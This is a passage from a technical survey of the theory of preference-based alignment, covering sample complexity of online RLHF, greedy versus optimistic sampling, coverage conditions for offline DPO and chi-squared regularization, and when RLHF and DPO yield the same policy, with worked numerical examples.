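where g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate and α is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. One factor of d_E is for the number of responses that can still surprise the learner. The other is for the repetitions, since each measurement has to be precise enough that the errors don't add up. With d_E = 10, g = 0.1 and reward differences of at most 1, the formula gives about 260,000 labels. If the differences can reach 5, it gives about 226 million.

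This count does not grow with the number of responses the algorithm samples, as it would if labelers judged every sample. But in the example with one good response, the reward functions disagree about every untried response, so labelers may have to judge nearly all of them.

The method also requires a known noise model with a positive slope. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if either condition fails, the labels may not determine the best policy. Noise-free labels can fail to determine it because they reveal only the order of the rewards, as in Knox and colleagues' example of choosing between a safe and a risky action.

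### A single neuron

These bounds help only if the eluder dimension is small. Even a single artificial neuron can have an exponentially large one. Suppose the neuron computes

r(v) = max(0, w·v − 1/2)

where v is the embedding of a response and both v and the weights w have length 1. A response that points in exactly the same direction as w gets a reward of 1/2, and any response at least 60 degrees away gets 0.

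In d dimensions, we can choose at least e^(d/8) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. The directions within 60 degrees of a given one make up at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the sphere, so we can keep adding new directions until we have that many. If each of these directions is a possible response, any one of them could be the only response with a positive reward. With 111 inputs, the neuron can reproduce the example with a million responses. With 2,048 inputs, its eluder dimension is at least about 10¹¹¹.

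The neuron has only d weights to learn, and predicting labels for randomly drawn responses is easy because almost all of them have reward 0. The problem is hard only for a learner that has to find the good response.

The eluder dimension is also a pessimistic measure, because it allows an opponent to choose any sequence of prompts and responses. Xie and colleagues use a measure called coverability, which depends on the policies that the learner might use. It is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ satisfies

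π(y|x) ≤ C μ(y|x)

for every policy in the class, every prompt and every response. The learner doesn't have to know μ. For a single prompt, C equals the sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. If no prompt has more than 100 possible responses, C is at most 100, however many prompts there are and however complicated the reward class is.

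The number of comparisons that Exploratory Preference Optimization needs grows in proportion to C, the logarithm of the number of policies, and 1/ε². The reference policy does not have to cover good responses. But C is large if the policies in the class put most of their probability on entirely different responses. For a million policies that each always give a different response, C is a million.

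### Greedy sampling

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (October 2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues proved that with a KL penalty, a learner can leave out the bonus and still have logarithmic regret. In each round, the learner computes the best policy for the fitted reward and compares a response from it with one from the reference policy. The method is greedy because it uses the fitted reward as is, although the responses are still random.

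If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps every policy that could be optimal within a factor of e^η of the reference policy. Every response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps some probability, so the learner continues to explore without a separate exploration mechanism. The regret bound is of order e^η d_E log(|R|T/δ), omitting some further dependence on η.

A paper of September 2026 removed the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, start from the fact that the regret in a round is at most η times the average squared error of the fitted reward under some policy of the same form. With numerical ratings, the total squared error on responses from all earlier policies is at most 72 log(2|R|T³/δ). Any two of the policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on any response, so the average squared error in round t is at most

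72 e^(2η) log(2|R|T³/δ)/(t − 1)

Adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives about log T, so regret is at most of order

η e^(2η) log T · log(|R|T/δ)

They prove a bound of the same order for Bradley–Terry comparisons. They also improve the constants for general preferences, which may contain cycles. In that setting, they find that the 2025 proof multiplies d_E by ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η), and they reduce this factor to ηe^η. At η = 5, the factor falls from about 4 × 10²¹ to about 740.

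The exponential factor can matter far more than the logarithm. The table uses the earlier example of one good response among a million, with a uniform reference policy and rewards of 0 and 1. The third column gives the per-round loss for a learner that always follows the reference policy.

| η | Best policy's probability of the good response | Loss per round from keeping the reference policy | e^(2η) | Coverability |
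|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0000007 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.014% | 0.000027 | 22,000 | 148 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.0021 | 490 million | 22,000 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.31 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.05 million |

At η = 1, logarithmic regret is easy to achieve. A learner that ignores all its labels has a regret of about 0.7 after a million rounds, because the best policy hardly ever gives the good response either. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes the same point about offline learning, where the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data if the penalty is strong enough. At η = 20, finding the good response matters, but e^(2η) is so large that the bound is useless for any practical number of rounds.

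Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but a simple example shows that some of it is. Suppose there are only two responses, η = 20, and the reference policy gives the better one once in 22,000 samples. The reward class contains one function that gives both responses the same reward and another that gives the rare one 1 more. Both functions fit the data equally well until the rare response appears, so a greedy learner that happens to use the first function keeps sampling from the reference policy. It takes about 11,000 rounds on average to see the rare response, and loses about 0.5 in each round. An optimistic learner tries the rare response almost immediately.

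Xie and colleagues had already proved a similar result for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two possible responses where, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best policy. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

Optimism helps in these cases because only one unfamiliar response is worth trying. It can't help much when a million responses are equally unfamiliar.

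### Greedy or optimistic?

Wang, Hong and Wang conclude from the two bounds that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2η) log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. With d_E = 1,000 and a million rounds, that condition holds when η is below about 2.1, or β is above about 0.47, for rewards between 0 and 1. In a simulation with numerical ratings, three prompts, three responses and five reward functions, greedy sampling had much lower regret over 5,000 rounds than the optimistic method when η was small or moderate, but the optimistic method had lower regret when η was large.

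Wu, Yang and colleagues got a slightly different result at η = 1. In their simulations with six responses and comparison labels, regret grew at about the same rate for both methods but was slightly higher for greedy sampling. The two experiments used different feedback and bonuses, and both were tiny compared with a language model.

A learner may also identify the best response long before its policy has the right probabilities. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, counts only the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks first. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a constant no matter how long it runs. This result assumes that the true reward is in the class and that every reward function in the class scores its best response above all others by at least some fixed margin.

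The class with one good response among a million meets these conditions, with a margin of 1. But at η = 1, the good response first appears in a comparison after about half a million rounds on average, and until then the top-ranked response is almost certainly wrong. The constant is therefore at least in the hundreds of thousands.

### Widely spaced rewards

The bounds for greedy sampling assume rewards between 0 and 1. If the rewards range over an interval of length R, the factor e^(2η) becomes e^(2ηR). Comparisons add a second exponential factor that does not depend on the penalty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the choice of the second response.

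Suppose the current policy's responses have a reward 9 higher than the reference policy's, and the best possible response has a reward 10 higher. Against the reference policy, the current responses win 99.988 percent of comparisons and the best response would win 99.995 percent. The difference is less than one comparison in 10,000, so the labels provide little evidence that improvement is possible. If the best response were compared directly with the current ones, it would win 73 percent of the time.

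Their algorithm therefore periodically makes the latest policy the source of the second response. It also adds the bonus to the estimated probability of winning rather than to the reward. They prove that when a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in the probability of winning. The number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially in R, whereas it grows exponentially in earlier online guarantees, including the one for Exploratory Preference Optimization.

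### Other penalties and cyclic preferences

Logarithmic regret does not depend on the KL penalty in particular. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* considers penalties of the form

E_ref[f(ρ)], where ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

and f is a convex function. The usual KL penalty has f(ρ) = ρ log ρ. For the optimistic method, the paper's regret bound is of order η C_f d_E log(|R|T/δ), where the constant C_f depends on the penalty. The theorem covers forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a mixture of KL and chi-squared. It excludes total variation and chi-squared alone.

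The constant C_f is the largest possible value of 1/(ρf″(ρ)). This is 1 for the usual KL penalty, below 1 for the mixture with chi-squared, and the largest ratio ρ for forward KL. In the example with a million responses, a forward KL penalty with η = 2 lets the best policy give the good response half the time. The ratio is then about 500,000, so C_f is large and reflects the search that the usual penalty made unnecessary at low η.

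Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, extend fast rates to preferences that no reward function can represent. In their model,

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(φ(x, y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y₂))

where Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that swapping the responses reverses the preference. Other functions can take the place of σ. Two features are enough for a cycle. If the features of A, B and C are unit vectors at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 0.8 and −0.8, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

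Since every response may lose to another, the learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average once the penalty is included. If the penalty treats the three responses in this cycle alike, the equilibrium policy gives each of them a third of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that for any strongly convex penalty (one whose curvature never falls below some positive level), the shortfall from equilibrium is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ.

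For greedy sampling, this gives a regret bound of order η m⁴ (log T)²/C_min, where C_min measures how well the available responses cover the m features. The bound has no exponential factor in η, but it requires the responses to cover the features, and its m⁴ factor is 100 million when there are 100 features. A second method explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bound has no explicit factor of m and depends on the rank of Θ, which can be much smaller than m, but it grows like √T rather than (log T)².

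## How well must a fixed dataset cover the possible responses?

With a fixed dataset, no new labels can correct the reward model when it overrates a response. Training makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards overrated responses. The reward model's score can then keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

### A lucky summary

Suppose summaries A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and −1. Labelers compared A with B 10,000 times but A with C only three times. C has an 18 percent chance of winning at least two of its three comparisons. If it wins two, maximum likelihood estimates its reward as log 2, or 0.69, above A's, while B's estimate is only about 0.5 above A's. A policy that always picks the summary with the highest fitted reward then picks C, whose true reward is 1.5 lower than B's.

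This reward model is accurate on its own data. The root-mean-square error in its reward differences is about 0.04, because C appears in only 3 of the 10,003 comparisons. The failure becomes more likely when there are more responses to choose from. With 20 summaries like C, each compared three times, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one wins at least two of its comparisons.

### Ranking by the lower bound

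Pessimism means judging a policy by the lowest value that the data plausibly allow. Optimistic online learners do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty. In the example, the standard error is about 1.2 for C's estimate and 0.02 for B's. Subtracting two standard errors gives −1.8 for C and 0.46 for B, so the learner picks B. The drawback is that it would reject C even if C were the best summary.

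For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues give each policy the value

ŵ·(φ_π − v) − f √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v))

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, Σ is the matrix of compared feature differences, λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix added to Σ, and f is the bound on the error in the fitted weights. The vector v is a reference point, such as the features of a common response. Without v, the penalty could be huge because of uncertainty that doesn't affect which response is better. For example, comparing two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) provides no information about the first weight, but that weight doesn't affect which of the two is better.

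The guarantee holds because, with high probability, the chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the lower bound of any other policy π*. The lower bound of π* is in turn at most two penalties below π*'s true value. The loss relative to π* is therefore at most twice the penalty for π*, however poorly the data cover everything else. Relative to B, the loss is at most about 0.08.

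Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which a learner that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks like 1/√n. The first learner's loss can persist only if the comparisons that would reveal its mistake don't accumulate, for example if a dataset of a billion comparisons still had only three between A and C. A matching lower bound shows that, among problems with a given coverage of the best policy, no method improves on pessimism's worst case by more than a constant factor.

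### Beyond linear rewards

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues extend pessimism to general reward classes. They measure the size of a class by its bracketing number, which is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the whole class. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, whose gaps for the two possible labels never add up to more than ε. It contains every reward function whose predicted probabilities lie between the two.

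Suppose a reward has a single weight between 0 and 1, and feature differences are at most 1. Changing the weight by 0.02 changes the probability of either label by at most 0.005, so 50 brackets are enough to cover this infinite class at ε = 0.01. The logarithm of the bracketing number replaces ln |R| in the bounds. For linear rewards with m features, this logarithm is of order m log(1/ε) when the lengths of the weights and features are fixed.

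The learner keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a set allowance of the best. It then chooses the policy with the largest advantage over a reference distribution, judging each policy by the remaining function least favourable to it. The reference is usually a distribution that generated responses for the dataset. With an allowance of 2, some remaining functions score C 1.7 below A, but all of them score B at least about 0.46 above A. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty in practice.

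Their concentrability coefficient measures how well the data cover a target policy. For any reward function r in the class, let h = r* − r be its error. The coefficient is

C_r = the largest value, over all r, of [average of h(y) − h(y′)] / √(average of (h(y₁) − h(y₀))² over the compared pairs)

where y comes from the target policy and y′ from the reference distribution. If the result is negative, the coefficient is 0. It is large if some function can fit the compared pairs well and still undervalue the target policy. Connectivity asks a similar question about all the evaluation responses, whereas this coefficient concerns one policy and counts only undervaluation.

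With A as the reference and no restriction on the rewards, the coefficient is about 1 for a policy that always writes B and 58 for one that always writes C. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so competing with the C policy takes about 3,300 times as many as competing with the B policy. The coefficient is 0 when the target is the reference distribution, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the responses it started from.

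When the reward class is restricted, preference data can cover responses that nobody compared. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and labelers compare only the first two. The third differs from the second in the same way that the second differs from the first, so under a linear reward the labels also determine how good the third is. With the second response as the reference, the coefficient for the unseen response is 1. Song and colleagues treat the unseen response as the best, but their published weights of 10 and 1 make it the worst. Reversing the weights fixes this and gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the exact solution then produces the unseen response 99 percent of the time.

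Song and colleagues tested this with 100 responses, 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Without shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses but had no information about which were good.

A dataset can cover each step of a response well but cover the whole response poorly. If each of ten steps is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, the whole sequence is 1,024 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that when labelers compare whole sequences, good coverage of the individual steps can't guarantee learning, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

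### Every policy or one good policy

Much of the disagreement about offline methods concerns which policies the data must cover. Suppose the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. Coverage of every policy, also called global coverage, requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y|x) ≤ C_glo π_ref(y|x)

for every policy, prompt and response. If this includes policies that always give the same response, the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so C_glo would have to be at least that large. Only a restricted policy class can make this condition useful.

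Coverage of a single policy requires only that

C^π = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π

is moderate for one good policy. This coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself, and 100 for a policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1 percent of the time. Pessimistic methods need the second condition. Methods that simply trust the fitted reward generally need coverage of every policy they might end up with.

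### Where DPO can put its probability

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs global coverage and that RLHF with a fixed reward model needs less. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives responses y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, so a policy can fit the labels perfectly and still put any amount of probability on y₃.

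The argument holds even if the absolute values of DPO's implicit rewards are nearly right, which comparisons cannot establish. Suppose both implicit rewards are too low by s. The probabilities of y₁ and y₂ then add up to exp(−s/β) instead of 1, and y₃ gets the rest. With β = 0.1, y₃ gets about 10 percent of the probability if s is 0.01 and 39 percent if s is 0.05. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the objective that DPO is meant to maximize is minus infinity.

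RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so putting any probability on y₃ would make the penalty infinite. More generally, if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy covers all policies within this distance, with constant C_KL. If E is the average squared reward error on the data, the loss is at most of order C_KL √E for RLHF. For DPO, under global coverage, it is at most of order C_glo √E.

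This separation depends heavily on y₃ having a probability of exactly zero, but a language model normally gives every text a nonzero probability. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is 20, which is enough for a policy to give a one-in-a-billion response 95 percent of the time. If no response is rarer than that, C_KL is at least 950 million and C_glo is a billion. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded KL divergence can permit exponentially large probability ratios. They conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty can't succeed when the data cover only one good policy.

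They also tested HyPO, a hybrid that adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, it raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2 to 46.4 percent and reduced its KL divergence from 45 to 27. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. Controlling the divergence on fresh samples therefore helps without any new preference labels, but it doesn't explain the whole advantage of online methods, because PPO still had higher win rates.

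### A stronger penalty

The reply of Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, is that an offline method can succeed with coverage of one good policy if it uses a different penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

½ × average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)² over responses from π_ref

which equals (C^π − 1)/2. Penalizing it therefore means penalizing poor coverage directly. The KL divergence can miss poor coverage: a policy that puts 1 percent of its probability on a one-in-a-billion response has a KL divergence of only about 0.15, but its C^π is about 100,000.

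The penalty works as a form of pessimism. Let E now be the average squared error in reward differences between two responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error when one of the responses comes from π is at most √(C^π E). For any β > 0,

√(C^π E) ≤ βC^π + E/(4β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting βC^π from the fitted value gives a lower bound, up to a constant, on the true value relative to the reference policy. This bound does not require a confidence set.

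The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward becomes β(z + log z) instead of β log z. The z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues keep because chi-squared alone can cut a response's probability to zero, making its reward impossible to recover from the policy. If β = 1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the implicit rewards differ by 2.9, compared with 1.4 under DPO, so a smaller change in the policy can represent the same preference. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under KL alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under π_ref. With the mixed penalty, the limit is of order 11.

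Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time, and a poor response, with reward 0, most of the rest of the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n). One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the class contains two reward functions that differ only in which rare response gets the 1. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The labels then fit both functions equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. It can't identify the response with reward 1, but it should be able to match the safe one, for which C^π is only 2.

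The table shows the exact solution for the wrong function. "Loss" is the true reward lost compared with always giving the safe response.

| β | Bad rare response, KL | Loss, KL | Bad rare response, mixed penalty | Loss, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.067 | 0.3% | 0.021 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.030 | 0.2% | 0.068 |

Even with its best β, the KL penalty loses about ten times as much as the mixed penalty does with its own best β. When β is too large, the mixed penalty does worse because it keeps the policy too close to the reference policy, which often gives the poor response. KL with β near 1/ln n loses only about 1/√n in this small example, so it doesn't show that KL fails for every β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction for that claim.

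At β = 0.05, KL also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, with the safe one falling from 50 to 4 percent. Developers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. In the linear example of Song and colleagues, this drop was desirable because the features indicated a better response outside the data, so the drop alone doesn't show whether training has gone wrong.

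If rewards range from 0 to R, the guarantee for χPO with a well-chosen β is a loss of at most order

V e^(2R) √(C^(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n)

relative to a target policy π*, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V limits the differences in implicit reward. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a class that contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. The right β depends on the unknown coverage of the target. A choice that ignores it replaces √C^(π*) with C^(π*), which is ten times worse when the coefficient is 100. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is not enough for any method.

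### Reward class or regularizer?

In the four-response example, both policies come from the same fitted reward, so they differ only because of the regularizer. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, so the improvement does not depend on skipping the reward model.

In the argument of Song and colleagues, the gap between DPO and RLHF comes from their rewards, since both methods start from a KL penalty. RLHF's reward model has bounded scores, while DPO's implicit reward for an uncovered response can take any value. If DPO searched only policies that are exactly optimal for rewards in RLHF's bounded class, none of them could put probability on y₃. Song and colleagues note that filtering out policies with a large KL divergence would also restore the guarantee, but nobody can filter a language model's policy class this way. HyPO's penalty on fresh samples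 is a practical substitute.

The function class also determines how much we can infer about other responses from the compared ones. Nika and colleagues measure coverage with reward features for RLHF and with policy features for DPO, so one dataset can cover the reward class well and the policy class badly. They add that poor coverage remains a problem for both methods when a KL penalty is the only safeguard.

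A newer result seems to contradict this, but it concerns the penalized objective, as the logarithmic regret bounds do. Wu and colleagues, in their work on f-divergences, cite a 2025 proof by Zhao and others that offline learning with a KL penalty needs only on the order of 1/ε samples when the data cover a single policy. That policy must be the best one for the penalized objective. In the four-response example with β = 0.05, it gives the excellent rare response 96 percent of the time, and its C^π is about 1,800. Huang and colleagues' guarantee concerns true reward alone and can use the safe response as its target.

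*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests pessimism outside language models by training simulated robots from an existing set of recorded behaviour. The method fits several reward and value estimates and gives less weight to future rewards where these estimates disagree most. It performed well with as few as ten preference queries on some manipulation tasks. It also chooses which recorded clips people should compare, so its results reflect better queries as well as more cautious training.

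## When do RLHF and DPO reach the same policy?

Song and colleagues showed a difference between RLHF and DPO in a setting where RLHF's reward model has bounded scores but DPO's implicit reward can take any value. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same set of solutions if they search the same reward functions, regardless of how many comparisons the data contains or which responses it covers.

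In the earlier example with two equally likely summaries, rewards of 2 and 1, and β = 1, the policy trained with RLHF writes the better summary with probability 0.73. DPO raises the probability of that summary until the implicit rewards differ by 1, which also happens at 0.73.

### Two projections

The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, H(π), which is larger when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. The implicit reward of a policy is then log π(y|x), and the reward class matches the policy class if it contains exactly these functions.

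Both methods start by finding the function in the class that makes the labels most probable, which is a KL projection of the data onto the class. DPO stops there, because the function it finds, log π̂, already corresponds to a policy π̂. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes, for each prompt,

E[r̂(x, y)] + H(π) = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ P)

where P is the distribution proportional to exp r̂ and Z(x) is its normalizer. Only the last term depends on π, so the second stage is also a projection, which finds the policy in the class closest to P. But if r̂ is log π̂, then P is π̂ itself, so the second projection changes nothing.

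The proof assumes that both stages reach the exact optimum. It doesn't determine which solution training will produce if several fit equally well, which can happen when the dataset leaves out some responses.

With a reference policy, the theorem also requires realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the policies that fit the labels best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Swamy and colleagues make this assumption because their reward class still consists of the functions log π. The ideal RLHF policy is then proportional to π_ref multiplied by π̂, and the policy class may not contain it. The assumption is strong, because labels that never contradict each other have no best fit among all possible policies.

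Shi and colleagues avoid this assumption by including the reference policy in their definition of matching classes. Their reward class contains the functions β log(π/π_ref). If RLHF fits the reward function corresponding to π̂, its objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π̂) plus a constant, so it returns π̂. This holds even if neither class contains its target.

Building the reward model and the policy from the same network doesn't guarantee that they can represent the same reward functions. The reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When Swamy and colleagues built them this way, online training with a fixed reward model still did better than offline DPO.

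### When a class is too weak

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited preference labels and exact optimization. They allow reward and policy classes that don't match each other or don't contain the true reward or the optimal policy. They score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Class that lacks its target | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tie | Both methods find the best policy |
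| Only the policy class | RLHF, or a tie | RLHF learns the true reward and picks the best available policy for it |
| Only the reward class | DPO, or a tie | DPO can fit the labels exactly, while RLHF optimizes a wrong reward |
| Both, and the classes match | Tie | Both methods fit the same reward |
| Both, and the policy class allows more rewards | Either | RLHF has fewer rewards to choose from, but a worse fit can lead to a better policy |
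| Both, and the reward class is larger | Either | RLHF can fit the labels better, but its reward may still mislead the policy |

One of their examples has two good summaries, A and B, with reward 1, and a bad one, C, with reward 0. The reference policy produces each with equal probability, and β is 0.1. The policy class has a single parameter t, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ and 1. The implicit reward of C is therefore always halfway between those of A and B, so no policy in the class can give both good summaries a higher implicit reward than the bad one.

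A and B are tied in the labels, and both beat C. In this class, raising A above C lowers B below C by the same amount, so DPO ends at t = 0, where the policy produces all three equally often and scores 0.667. RLHF learns the true reward, and its policy doesn't have to give A and B equal probability. The best policy in the class produces just one of the two almost every time and scores 0.890. A policy that could split its probability between A and B would score 0.959.

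RLHF loses its advantage when β is above 1/3, because the uniform policy is then the best in the class. Training could also miss the better policy, because the objective's gradient is zero at t = 0 and exact gradient ascent from the reference policy would never move. Random sampling would soon push it away, however.

Restricting the reward class instead reverses the result. RLHF fits a constant reward, so it keeps the reference policy and scores 0.667, while DPO scores 0.959.

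When both classes are too weak, the method that fits the labels better can produce the worse policy. In a variant of the example, the reward class contains a single function, with rewards of 0.1 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C. This function wrongly ranks B below C and fits the labels worse than the constant reward that DPO learns. RLHF still scores 0.729 against 0.667 for DPO, because its policy writes A often enough to raise the total probability of a good summary from 67 to 76 percent.

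### The effect of pair counts

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the implicit rewards of all policies in the class as a curved surface in the space of reward functions. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO projects the true reward onto this surface, weighting each pair of responses by how often labelers compared it. The weights don't matter if the true reward is on the surface, but if it isn't, they can determine whether training improves the policy.

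Their example uses the same one-parameter class, with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The table shows the policies for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Training | Probability of B (best) | Probability of A | Probability of C (worst) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs A and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
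| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all pairs A and B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes A more likely than C. In this policy class, that lowers the probability of B, the best response, and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. This happens when labelers compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. The paper proves the result for large β, but in this example it holds for every β. More labels or better coverage wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels and a reference policy that gives every response equal probability. RLHF avoids the problem only because its reward class contains the true reward. If the class were misspecified, the learned reward would also depend on the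 pair counts.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These terms may change the fitted reward only in ways that leave the best RLHF policy unchanged, to a first approximation. In the example, A and B must get the same term. The learner can then add 1.5 to both and use t only to put B ahead of A by 1. That reproduces all the true reward differences, so the pair counts no longer affect t. AuxDPO gives t = −0.5, while RLHF gives about −1. The two values are close only when β is large.

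In tests on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO scored the preferred response above the rejected one more often than DPO did in all 12 comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25 percent of questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27 percent after training with DPO, and 39 percent after training with AuxDPO.

The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. When a model has more parameters than the dataset has responses, the condition on the extra terms will usually force them all to zero. The version for large models therefore penalizes violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, and keeps the terms away from zero. The extra terms might also help by absorbing unreliable labels. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so their tests don't show how close AuxDPO comes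 to RLHF.

### When online DPO helps

Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy and gets new labels for them, which changes how often each pair appears in the training data. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO even when the reward and policy classes match.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and t must lie between −2 and 2. Labelers prefer A to B and B to C, but any policy in the class that makes A more likely than B also makes C more likely than B. If all pairs are equally common, offline DPO and RLHF both settle on a compromise between these preferences, with t at about 0.76 and a score of 15.6. As online DPO makes A more likely, it samples B and C together less often, so their comparison gets less weight. Training then raises t to its limit of 2, where the score is 20.3.

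The unlimited offline labels already contained all the information about these preferences, so the gain in this example comes entirely from weighting the pairs differently. Refitting the reward model to pairs from the current policy should therefore help RLHF too.

Changing the weights doesn't help when A and B both have a reward of 12. The labels show a tie, so online DPO returns to t = 0 and scores 8. RLHF with the true reward doesn't have to reproduce the tie, so it can choose either response and score 9.9.

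Shi and colleagues found the same result with PILAF, a sampling rule designed to make online DPO follow the true objective. PILAF sometimes draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise it draws one from a version pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. The match with the true objective is approximate and gets worse as the range of rewards grows. If every implicit reward difference is within 0.1 of the true one, their bound allows the weight of a pair to be off by up to about 5 percent when rewards span a range of 1, and up to about 60 percent when they span a range of 4.

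### Tests with GPT-2 Large

To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on 5,000 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing harmlessness model, also based on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward. They then trained RLHF and online DPO policies on 10,000 prompts and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

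In the strong reward condition, RLHF used the true reward. In the weak reward condition, it used a reward model in which only the last block of layers and the scoring layer were trained. The weak policy was trained with the first half of its network's blocks frozen.

RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, while online DPO did better when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was too. When neither was restricted, multiplying the rewards by 4 gave RLHF a clear advantage, as the PILAF bound would suggest.

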